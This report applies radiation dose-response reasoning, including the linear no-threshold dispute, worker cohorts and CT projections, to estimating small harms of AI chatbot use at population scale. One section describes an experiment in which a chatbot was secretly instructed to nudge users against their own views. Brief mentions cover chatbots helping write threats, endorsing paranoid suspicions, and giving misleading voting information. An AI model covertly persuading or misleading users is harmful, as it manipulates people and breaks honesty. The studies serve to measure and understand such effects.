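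The calculation also assumes that people use the imagined chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the conversations in the study were about software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any type. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. Each tenth of a chatbot's traffic that moved from software to relationships would raise the overall rate by at least 0.7 percentage points. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude, even if both answered the same questions in the same way.

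### What a dose of AI would be

These differences between topics make it hard to define a dose of AI. An hour of fixing code is a very different exposure from an hour of discussing whether one's colleagues are spies. Conversations are no better a unit than hours, because a conversation can be a single question about the weather or, as in some that Sharma and colleagues studied, more than 200 exchanges about a failing relationship.

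Radiation protection dealt with a similar difficulty through the weights in effective dose. An assessor could try the same with AI, using the topic of conversation in place of the type of radiation and the user's vulnerability in place of the organ's sensitivity. The weights could start from the study of Claude, in which the potential for disempowerment was more than eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software, and generally rose with the user's vulnerability. But these ratios come from a classifier applied to the text, and weights for a dose would have to reflect how much harm followed. The weights would probably also differ for each harm. Software conversations, for example, might need a low weight for delusions and a high one for losing the ability to program.

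Exposure can also depend on whether a chatbot keeps a record of earlier conversations. If it does, a suspicion that a user mentioned in January can shape an answer in March, and 50 conversations may work more like one long conversation than 50 separate ones. Two people with the same hours, topics and number of conversations could then have different exposures because only one of them had switched memory on.

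The product also changes, so unlike a millisievert, an hour of use does not represent a constant dose. OpenAI estimates that a single update to ChatGPT reduced undesired responses in difficult conversations about mental health by 65%. By the time a three-year study is finished, the version it measured may no longer exist.

People's exposure to AI is very unequal, however it is measured. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Use also varies within countries. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 American adults, reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% used AI for personal activities every day, 16% weekly, 26% occasionally and 38% never.

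Suppose that the daily users in that poll spend an hour a day with AI, the weekly users an hour a week and the occasional users an hour a month. Adults then average about 88 hours a year. The daily users spend 365 hours each and account for 87% of the total, while everyone else spends 52 hours or fewer. If harm is proportional to hours, an assessor needs only the average. But if harm begins only above, say, 100 hours a year, an assessor who used the average would conclude that nobody was harmed, even though a fifth of adults were above the threshold.

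Surveys also differ on how many people are exposed, partly because their questions differ. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots. That is fewer than the 62% who used AI in NORC's poll seven months earlier, probably because "AI" covers more than chatbots. Neither figure includes people affected only by someone else's use. When a man sends his former partner threats that a chatbot helped him write, or accuses a neighbour of spying because a chatbot agreed with him, the victim's exposure is zero if it is measured in hours of use.

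### Wrong answers about voting

Two figures from the American midterm elections of November 2026 might be multiplied to estimate how many people AI misled about how to vote. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, found that 13.9% of their October answers about voting procedures were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Multiplying 12% by 5.9% gives 0.7%, or about 700,000 misled people for every 100 million adults.

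That number is not an estimate of how many people AI misled. The 12% includes people who only planned to use AI and may never have done so. The 12% is also a share of people, while the 5.9% is a share of answers, and the poll does not show how many questions each person asked. If each answer independently had a 5.9% chance of being misleading, someone who asked five questions would have a 26% chance of receiving at least one misleading answer.

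The products differed greatly too. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If voters divided their questions equally among these three, about 23% of the answers would be wrong or outdated. If 90% of the questions went to ChatGPT and the rest were split equally between the other two, the share would be about 12%. The second case is probably closer to reality, at least for Claude. Surveys by the research group Epoch AI found that only 3% to 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in March and April 2026.

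Error rates also depend heavily on the questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner took their wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search engine, not necessarily what they ask a chatbot. Across all their election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of election answers contained one. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% could seriously mislead. Multiplying the same 12% of adults by each of these rates would give totals that differ by up to a factor of seven.

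None of the tests measured what voters did with the answers. A wrong answer causes harm only if the voter believes it, acts on it and would otherwise have got it right. Some voters check an official website, and others would have found the same outdated date through a search engine. Estimating the harm from AI again means subtracting how often the same people would have made the same mistake without it, and that rate is missing.

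Confusing people with conversations can also make consistent figures look contradictory. In Labow's poll, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, found such requests in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both figures could be true, even though the second is a thousand times smaller. If one user in ten asks for voting advice in one of every 1,000 conversations, and all users have the same number of conversations, the requests make up 0.01% of the total.

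Exposure also changes over time. In that October analysis, 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, but on Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An assessor who used the October figure would have underestimated exposure about tenfold on the day when a wrong answer about polling hours could do the most damage. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Fewer people tend to vote in those contests, so the same number of changed votes is more likely to change the result.

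## What to assume about effects too small to observe: the linear no-threshold dispute

Researchers can usually detect an effect only among people with large exposures, so an assessor has to assume how the risk shrinks as exposure falls towards zero. Even a complete record of who used a chatbot, how much and for what would not show how much harm the lightest users suffer. Radiation scientists have argued since the 1950s over what to assume about low doses and have not settled it, although they have much better data than anyone has on AI.

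### Seven curves through one point

Suppose that a dose of 100 units of some exposure harms 1% of the people who receive it, and that 1 billion people receive 0.1 unit each. A good study established the 1%, but nobody has studied doses anywhere near 0.1 unit. In the table, *r* is the probability that a dose *d* harms a person. The other letters are constants, chosen separately for each row so that every curve gives 1% at 100 units.

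| Response model | Formula | Shape | Cases among 1 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (LNT) | *r* = *kd* | Straight line from zero | 10,000 |
| Linear with a reduction factor | *r* = *kd*/1.5 at low doses | Straight line from zero, with a gentler slope at low doses | About 6,700 |
| Linear-quadratic | *r* = *ad* + *bd*² | Almost straight at first, then bends upwards | About 5,000 |
| Purely quadratic | *r* = *bd*² | Almost flat at first, then rises faster and faster | 10 |
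| Threshold at 1 unit | *r* = 0 up to 1 unit, then *k*(*d* − 1) | Flat at zero, then a straight line | 0 |
| Steeper at low dose | *r* = *kd* × e^(−*cd*) | Rises quickly, then flattens | About 20,000 |
| Beneficial at low dose (hormesis) | *r* = −*ad* + *bd*² | Dips below zero, then rises | 1,100 fewer than with no exposure |

A dose of 0.1 units is a thousandth of 100 units, so on a straight line it carries a thousandth of the risk, or 1 in 100,000, which makes 10,000 cases among a billion people. On a purely quadratic curve it carries a millionth of the risk, which makes 10 cases. Three rows needed a further assumption: in the linear-quadratic row, that the two terms contribute equally at 100 units; in the row for a steeper curve, that the slope near zero is twice the average slope up to 100 units; and in the hormesis row, that doses below 10 units are protective.

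Radiation scientists call the reduction factor the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF). They divide the slope observed at high doses by the DDREF to estimate the slope for doses that are low or received slowly. A DDREF of 1.5 reduces the slope but leaves a straight line down to zero, so the model still has no threshold.

Which curve is plausible depends on how the harm occurs, and different harms from the same chatbot could follow different curves. If every answer about medicines has the same small chance of containing a dangerous mistake, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of answers. If people come to harm only when two wrong answers seem to confirm each other, someone who asks half as many questions receives about a quarter as many such pairs, which gives a quadratic curve. A threshold would make sense if users recovered completely from short sessions. The curve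 would be steeper at low doses if hearing a false story for the first time did most of the damage. There could be hormesis if a few minutes of conversation eased loneliness while several hours a day replaced time with other people.

### Why doses add up only on a straight line

The billion people in the example receive 100 million units in total. If a million people received 100 units each instead, the total dose would be the same, and every curve in the table would give 10,000 cases. Spreading that dose over a billion people still gives 10,000 cases on the linear curve, but it gives 10 on the quadratic curve and 20,000 on the curve that is steeper at low doses.

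To see why only a straight line avoids such changes, suppose that the total harm depends on nothing but the summed dose. Two people who receive doses *a* and *b* must then have the same expected harm between them as one person who receives both doses and another who receives none:

*r*(*a*) + *r*(*b*) = *r*(*a* + *b*) + *r*(0)

Since *r* counts only the extra harm from the exposure, *r*(0) is zero. Setting *b* equal to *a* shows that doubling the dose must double the risk. By the same reasoning, tripling the dose must triple it, and so on. The only continuous curve that satisfies this for all doses is a straight line through zero. An assessor still has to use an average slope, because the same dose is more dangerous to some people than to others.

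### What bomb survivors and nuclear workers show

The most important evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP noted that the survivors' risk of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (mGy). The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and a whole-body dose of X-rays or gamma rays is about the same number in milligrays as in millisieverts. Below 100 mGy, ordinary variation in cancer rates and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The ICRP considers this evidence considerable but not decisive support for LNT.

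The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects 5 or 6 extra cancer deaths if 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv over a lifetime, on top of about 2,000 that would occur anyway. Chance alone moves that 2,000 up or down by about 40, so researchers need very large groups to detect the extra deaths. They also need people more typical than the atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant and had lived through the bombing itself.

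Nuclear workers meet both needs. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023) followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States who had worn radiation badges. The average worker accumulated about 18 mGy, and 28,089 of them died of solid cancers. Richardson and colleagues fitted the model

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + *βZ*)

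where *Z* is a worker's total dose in grays, not counting the most recent ten years, since cancers take time to develop. The baseline is the rate for workers of the same country, age, sex, birth period and social position, and with a similar length of employment. They estimated *β* at 0.52, so a dose of one gray (1,000 mGy) raises the death rate from solid cancers by 52%. For the average worker's 18 mGy, the increase is about 1%.

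They then repeated the analysis after excluding higher doses.

| Total doses included | Increase in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The slope became steeper as the higher doses were excluded, whereas a quadratic curve or one with a high threshold would be expected to become gentler. The estimate for doses up to 50 mGy is still clearly above zero, which extends the evidence below the doses at which the survivor data become unclear. But for doses up to 20 mGy, the interval runs from strong protection to a risk three times the central estimate, so these data cannot rule out a threshold at 10 or 20 mGy. They also don't prove that the curve is steeper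 at low doses, because adding a bend to the model improved its fit only modestly.

Richardson and colleagues had no records of who smoked, so they checked indirectly whether smoking explained the result. Excluding lung cancer lowered the slope only slightly, to 46% per gray. They also found little evidence that radiation dose was related to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause. Both results make smoking an unlikely explanation.

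The differences between groups of workers are harder to dismiss. Among people who started work before 1958, the slope was 20% per gray, and its confidence interval included zero. Among those who started later, it was 122%. That is a sixfold gap, whereas the two straight-line models in the earlier table differ by a factor of only 1.5. Early badges were less accurate, which may explain part of the gap, and Richardson and colleagues advise caution in comparing such groups.

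Other studies find positive slopes of different sizes. An analysis of male bomb survivors found 32% per sievert, which is statistically compatible with the workers' 52%. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues found 28% per sievert for cancers other than leukaemia among 167,003 British radiation workers (*Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, 2018). Many of these workers are also in the three-country study, so the two results are not independent. At Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant where early doses were high and poorly measured, the slope was a quarter to a third of that in the three-country study.

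Such results can be fragile. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries found that the risk of dying from cancer rose by 97% per sievert. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that the increase became smaller and was no longer statistically significant when researchers excluded the Canadian workers, whose doses were uncertain.

Picano and Vano (2024), in *Updated Estimates of Radiation Risk for Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, take the strongest view in favour of LNT. They argue that recent studies have refuted the belief that low doses do less harm per unit than high doses, and they add that low doses may even do more. They suggest this is because a high dose often kills a cell, whereas a low dose may leave it alive to pass on its damage. The worker study supports a DDREF close to 1, since it found no sign of a lower risk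 per unit of dose at low doses, but "refuted" is too strong given how much the slopes vary between groups.

### The argument from DNA repair

Since studies of people become uninformative at very low doses, both sides also appeal to biology. Radiation passes through the body in separate tracks. At very low doses, a cell receives either one track or none, so halving the dose halves the number of cells hit without making any hit milder. If a single track can start a cancer, however rarely, the risk is proportional to the dose. Cancers that require two tracks to damage the same cell add a quadratic term to the risk, but such double hits quickly become improbable as the dose falls.

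The EPA relies on this argument. It adds that one track can cause complex DNA damage, which cells are prone to repair incorrectly. Cardarelli and Ulsh (2018), in *It Is Time to Move Beyond the Linear No-Threshold Theory*, reply that repair is only one of several defences. Damaged cells can also destroy themselves or stop dividing, and the immune system can remove them. Cardarelli and Ulsh quote the biologists Trott and Rosemann, who point out that normal metabolism constantly damages DNA and that cells repair this damage with few errors, so they should repair a little extra damage from radiation equally well.

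Efficient repair does not by itself produce a threshold. Suppose cells fail to repair one break in a million, whatever caused it. If radiation adds 1% more breaks, it also adds 1% more failures. Very efficient repair makes the line less steep but still straight. A threshold requires either perfect repair of the extra damage or some other effect that cancels out the failures.

Cardarelli and Ulsh propose such an effect, arguing that a small dose can stimulate the body's defences, which then also deal with damage from metabolism. If the total damage is no greater than before, the risk need not rise, and if it is smaller, the risk may fall. In support, they cite experiments on fruit flies, mice and human cells that found thresholds for mutations. These experiments are a fair answer to the EPA's claim that nobody had observed such a threshold.

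They do not settle the matter for cancer, because a mutation is only one step towards a tumour. In 2012, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged a threshold unlikely. They considered the body's later defences efficient but possible to bypass, and saw no reason to believe that these defences treat radiation-induced tumours differently from others. But the further steps between mutation and tumour are a problem for the EPA too. In a report quoted by Cardarelli and Ulsh, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements warned that damage to single cells implies a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer only under certain conditions, one of which is that the later defences do not respond nonlinearly to dose. The dispute therefore depends on whether small doses strengthen those defences enough to offset the damage, which nobody has measured in people.

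### Hormesis

If small doses did more than offset the damage, they would prevent cancer. Several studies have found lower cancer rates in places with more natural radiation. But as *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* notes, those places are often at high altitude, where the air tends to be cleaner.

The same review describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town famous for radon, a radioactive gas. Its residents had low death rates from cancer, especially lung cancer, while residents of Beppu, a spa with much less radon, did not. This seemed to suggest that radon was beneficial. Six years later, another report divided Misasa's residents into two groups by the radon levels in their homes and found no difference between the groups. Something else about the town or its people probably explains the earlier result.

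Studies of nuclear workers can mislead in a similar way. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (Laurent, Samson and colleagues, 2022) found a strong "healthy worker effect" among 80,348 French workers. Workers tend to have lower death rates than the general population because people have to be reasonably fit to get and keep a job, so comparing them with the public could make radiation seem protective. Laurent and colleagues, like Richardson and colleagues, therefore also compared workers who had higher doses with those who had lower ones. In the French study, the risk of solid cancers rose with dose, although the rise was not statistically significant.

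In 2015 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received three petitions to stop relying on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, based largely on hormesis, the idea that low doses of radiation can be beneficial. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation rules, and noted that none of the authoritative national and international advisory bodies supported using it that way.

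### Who has to prove what

The EPA uses LNT as its default and would abandon it only if compelling evidence contradicted it. Cardarelli and Ulsh object that this reverses the practice in most sciences, where researchers start by assuming no effect and reject that assumption only when the data require it. They also call LNT unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always reply that the predicted risk exists but is too small to detect.

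For doses of a few milligrays, this complaint is justified. But it applies equally to the claim that there is a threshold at 5 mGy, since nobody could detect the small risk that would disprove it. At higher doses, evidence can count against LNT. If the slopes in the worker study had fallen towards zero as Richardson and colleagues excluded higher doses, that would have supported Cardarelli and Ulsh. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

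Below that level, the choice of a default depends on which mistake would be worse. If LNT is wrong, governments may spend heavily to remove harmless traces of radiation and frighten people unnecessarily, as Cardarelli and Ulsh believe they already do. If there is no threshold and governments assume one, people will develop cancers that nobody counts. The NRC acknowledged in 1991 that scientists had not firmly established the effects of very low doses, and adopted LNT as a matter of policy. In a 2026 proposal to loosen its rules, it still found no alternative model with enough scientific support that was ready for regulators to use.

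### The CT projection

The dispute returned to the news in April 2025 because of *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, in which Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues estimated how many cancers would eventually result from the computed tomography (CT) scans that Americans had in 2023. CT uses X-rays to build detailed images of the inside of the body.

The researchers began with 121,212 scans from a registry covering 143 hospitals and clinics, and sorted them into 418 groups by patient age, sex and type of scan. For each scan they simulated the dose to 18 organs. They then used software from the National Cancer Institute to convert the average doses in each group into a lifetime risk of cancer. They multiplied each group's risk by the number of such scans nationwide, leaving out scans in the last year of a patient's life because a cancer would not have time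 to develop.

Americans had about 93 million CT scans that year, and Smith-Bindman and colleagues projected about 103,000 cancers from them, or roughly one for every 900 scans. They projected a much higher risk for small children, with 20 cancers per 1,000 scans among girls under one, compared with 2 per 1,000 among girls aged 15 to 17. Adults still account for 91% of the projected cancers because they have almost all the scans. If CT use and doses stay the same, CT could eventually cause about 5% of new cancers in the United States, close to the share from alcohol.

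Smith-Bindman and colleagues calculated these 103,000 cancers rather than observing them. They used risk models mainly from BEIR VII, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences that relies heavily on data from the bomb survivors. For solid cancers, BEIR VII recommends a straight line with a DDREF of 1.5. The exact shape of the dose-response curve matters because many of the doses are below the range where the survivor data are clear. For instance, a routine scan of the abdomen and pelvis gives the colon of a woman in her fifties about 25 mGy.

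#### What the stated limits leave out

The published 90% limits run from 96,400 to 109,500, only about 6% on either side of the estimate. They account for uncertainty in the doses, the slope, the DDREF and the application of Japanese risks to Americans, but not in the shape of the curve. Smith-Bindman and colleagues also tried other assumptions about the number of scans, the doses, the share of children and the risk of lung cancer in women. These gave totals from 80,000 to 127,000, but all the calculations used the same kind of curve.

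Even if the risk is linear, the limits look too narrow. BEIR VII gives a range of 1.1 to 2.3 for the DDREF. Applied to all the solid cancers, a DDREF of 1.1 would change the total to roughly 137,000, and 2.3 would change it to roughly 70,000. The limits for single groups are also much wider than 6%. For women in their fifties, the projection is 10,400 cancers, with limits of 8,200 and 13,000. The calculation most likely treated the errors in different groups as largely independent, so they mostly cancelled out in the total. An error in the DDREF would not cancel, because it would shift the projection for every group in the same direction.

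An earlier projection also suggests that the uncertainty is wider than the stated limits. In 2009 other researchers used the same BEIR VII risk models and projected 29,000 cancers from CT scans in 2007, less than a third of the new figure. Smith-Bindman and colleagues attribute the difference to a 30% increase in scanning, better estimates of organ doses, and the inclusion of scans that image the same part of the body several times, which the earlier researchers could not count. Most of the increase therefore came from revised estimates of exposure, while the assumed relation between dose and risk stayed the same.

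#### The objection and the replies

In a letter to the journal, *Caution in Interpreting Results of CT-Cancer Association Study* (2025), Dimitroyannis and Calabrese objected to the curve itself. They called the study technically rigorous but said it relied on a deeply contested extrapolation. In their view, LNT "lacks empirical validation at diagnostic dose levels" and ignores evidence of thresholds and repair. O'Connor and Calabrese had made a related complaint ten years earlier in *Response to Comments on "Estimating Risks of Low Radiation Doses"* (2015). They accepted that BEIR VII acknowledges the limits of its method, but said it buries these statements deep in the report.

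*Caution in Interpreting Results of CT-Cancer Association Study—Reply* (2025), by Smith-Bindman, Berrington de Gonzalez and Miglioretti, begins with a different criticism. Hsu and colleagues thought the study's doses were too high because hospitals now use AI to reduce them. Smith-Bindman and her co-authors answer that nobody has shown that these techniques are widely used or have a measurable effect.

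In the original study, Smith-Bindman and colleagues defend the model by arguing that measuring lifetime risk in adults directly would mean following a very large population for decades, so any estimate available now has to use a model. They also note that several official bodies have published risk estimates broadly consistent with BEIR VII. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because these bodies rely on much of the same survivor data. The worker study better answers the claim that there is no evidence at diagnostic doses, because it found a positive slope below 50 mGy.

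The American College of Radiology made a broader objection, that no published study directly linked CT scans to cancer, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology criticizes prominent study claiming CT imaging causes cancer*. That claim is hard to defend for children. Picano and Vano describe a study of 948,174 people in nine European countries who had CT scans before the age of 22. Its results imply one or two extra blood cancers within 12 years of the scan for every 10,000 children scanned today.

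The American Association of Physicists in Medicine made the narrower point that there is no direct evidence that a CT scan gave any particular person cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AAPM responds to CT cancer risk study*. That is true, but it would be true even if the projection were exactly right, because doctors usually cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. The association also objected that the estimates assume the same risk for sick and healthy people. This criticism is stronger, since many patients who need scans will die of their illness before a cancer could appear. Smith-Bindman and colleagues accept that this may inflate their figure, although leaving out scans in the last year of life partly corrects for it.

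How much Dimitroyannis and Calabrese's objection would lower the total depends on where the threshold is. If it is at 10 mGy and risk rises above it with the same slope as under LNT, a dose of 25 mGy to the colon carries about 60% of the risk that LNT implies. If the threshold is at 50 mGy, that dose carries no risk, but a threshold that high fits poorly with the results for workers.

A threshold model, unlike LNT, would also require deciding what counts as one dose. Smith-Bindman and colleagues note that they get the same total whether they count 93 million scans or 62 million patients, because their model is linear. With a threshold at 30 mGy, two 25 mGy scans a year apart would be harmless if the body recovered completely in between, but not if the doses accumulated. An assessor who assumed a threshold for chatbot use would likewise have to decide whether it applied to a day, a week or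 a lifetime.

#### Two kinds of uncertainty

The published limits for CT cover only uncertainty within the model, that is, uncertainty about numbers such as the slope or the dose. They don't cover uncertainty about whether the model's curve has the right shape, so the 90% applies only if LNT is right.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that LNT is right and a 30% chance of a threshold above all CT doses. Weighting the projections by these probabilities gives about 72,000 cancers, but on this view the true number is either about 103,000 or zero. The chance that the true number lies within the published 90% limits is at most 63% (70% of 90%). The 70% is a judgement, and the scientists in this dispute would give very different figures.

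More data of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty within a model. In the example with a billion people, suppose a larger study found that between 0.95% and 1.05% of people who received 100 units suffered harm. The linear total would then be between 9,500 and 10,500 cases, and the quadratic total would be about 10. Both estimates would be more precise, but the linear one would still be about a thousand times the quadratic one.

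## Measuring small effects of AI on each user

An assessor can try to measure a chatbot's effect on its light users in a randomised trial, rather than assume it. But the smaller the effect, the more people the trial needs.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually give effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. On many outcomes, about two-thirds of people score within 1 SD of the average. No user would notice a rise in loneliness of 0.01 SD, but the total harm could still matter. Suppose 5% of a billion users are lonely enough to need help. If everyone's loneliness rose by 0.01 SD, about 1 million more people would become lonely enough to need help.

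Chance makes such effects hard to see. Even if a chatbot does nothing, two groups of people will differ a little in average loneliness. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of this chance difference, the standard error, is √(2/*n*) SD. By convention, researchers report an effect only if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. They also want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. For that, the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

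*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 15.7/*d*²

| Effect size | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 15.7 million |

The same rule applies to low doses of radiation. If risk is proportional to dose, the number of people a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the dose, as *Radiation Exposure and Lifetime Attributable Risk of Cancer Incidence and Mortality* notes. A dose of 100 mSv raises cancer deaths by about 5%, and according to *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident*, detecting this would take at least two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people each. At 10 mSv, each group would therefore need 10 million people, and at 1 mSv, a billion. If risk were instead proportional to the square of the dose, studying a tenth of the dose would take 10,000 times as many people.

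John Boice, a radiation epidemiologist quoted in *Epidemiology Without Biology*, pointed out that his field observes people instead of experimenting on them, so it cannot fully control for other differences between them. If people with higher radiation doses also smoke slightly more, adding more people to the study does not reduce the resulting error.

AI companies can measure small effects much more easily than radiation researchers, who cannot expose millions of people to radiation to count the cancers. A company can switch a feature on for a random half of its users, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including smoking. Detecting an effect of 0.001 SD takes two groups of 15.7 million, together only about 3% of a billion users, so a company as large as OpenAI could in principle do it.

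A company also has to measure the right outcome. It can count everyone's messages automatically, but it has to ask users how lonely they are, and some will not answer. Suppose a new feature causes 1% of users to stop answering surveys, and these users are 1 SD lonelier than average. The remaining users then look about 0.01 SD less lonely than the whole group is, which is enough to hide a real harm of 0.01 SD. Adding more users would not remove this error.

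Some harms are too rare for any trial to detect. The chatbot in the earlier example adds 1 in 10 million to each user's yearly chance of a serious injury, and a one-year trial would need about 1.6 trillion people in each group to detect that increase. An assessor would instead have to start from the chatbot's answers and estimate how often it gives dangerous advice and how often people follow it.

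### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close to the limit of what a study of a few thousand people can detect. They tested how far a company could shift its users' political views by secretly changing its chatbot. They built a chatbot with many of ChatGPT's features, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

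Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot used by 1,422 people to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally, such as when discussing jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. After eight weeks, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

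| Change in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same change, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The first row compares the change with the ordinary spread of opinion. The second measures it in steps between adjacent answers, such as from mild to strong agreement, so the covert arguments moved people by a twentieth of a step on average. The last row uses only one of the three questions and treats it as an imaginary referendum in which supporters vote yes and everyone else votes no, so a move from strong to mild opposition affects the first two rows but not the last. This makes the last row easy to understand but imprecise. For the covert arguments, its 95% confidence interval runs from a shift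 of 1.6 points away from the intended side to a shift of 3.7 points toward it.

According to the formula, detecting 0.034 SD takes about 13,600 people in each group, but only 2,566 people in all completed the final survey. Velez and colleagues could manage with so few because they had measured each participant's opinion of basic income six times before the experiment began, and could compare the final answers with what the earlier ones predicted. The formula is for studies without such earlier information. If earlier information explains a share *R*² of the variation between people, the number needed in each group falls to 15.7 × (1 − *R*²)/*d*². The researchers also sorted participants into blocks of 20 people with similar opinions, habits and trust in the chatbot, and randomised within each block, so that the groups started out nearly alike. Judging by the standard error, these steps improved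 precision roughly as much as having four or five times as many participants would have.

The result is still borderline. It is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues chose in advance, which detects only movement in the direction the chatbot argued, but the usual two-sided interval just touches zero. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a trial this precise would miss it about 40% of the time, even with the one-sided test.

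One reason the effect was small is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. The researchers estimate an effect of about 0.068 SD among people who did receive the arguments, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

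This gap is evidence about response models, because extrapolating linearly from one strong exposure to a few scattered weak ones would have greatly overstated the effect. The people who received covert arguments encountered them in about 2.7 conversations each. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, or roughly 150 words overall, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to word count, the covert arguments would have moved these people by about 0.25 SD, nearly four times the estimate.

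Fading may explain part of the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, but some participants had received their last covert argument weeks before the survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, an instruction to defend social media shifted opinion by 0.17 SD while it was active. The shift was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD, no longer statistically significant, about nine weeks after the instruction ended.

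Velez and colleagues also checked whether more exposure had a larger effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. This is weak evidence against a proportional effect, because a proportional effect would make the two groups differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for this trial to detect.

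### Whether effects grow with use

Other trials have examined what repeated conversations with chatbots do to loneliness and attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

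People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, meaning that they felt a need for it and were distressed without it. Fang and colleagues did not randomise the time people spent, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer, rather than longer use making them lonelier. The shape of the relationship is also uncertain, because they fitted straight lines. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28, so a few heavy users strongly influence the slope.

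Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how warm and personal they were, for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by adjusting the model's internal activity on a scale from cold and formal (−1) to intensely warm and personal (+1), with its normal behaviour at zero.

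Participants found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a warmth of about +0.5. Both measures were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.3. On this curve, making such a model slightly warmer would increase attachment, but making it as warm as possible would not.

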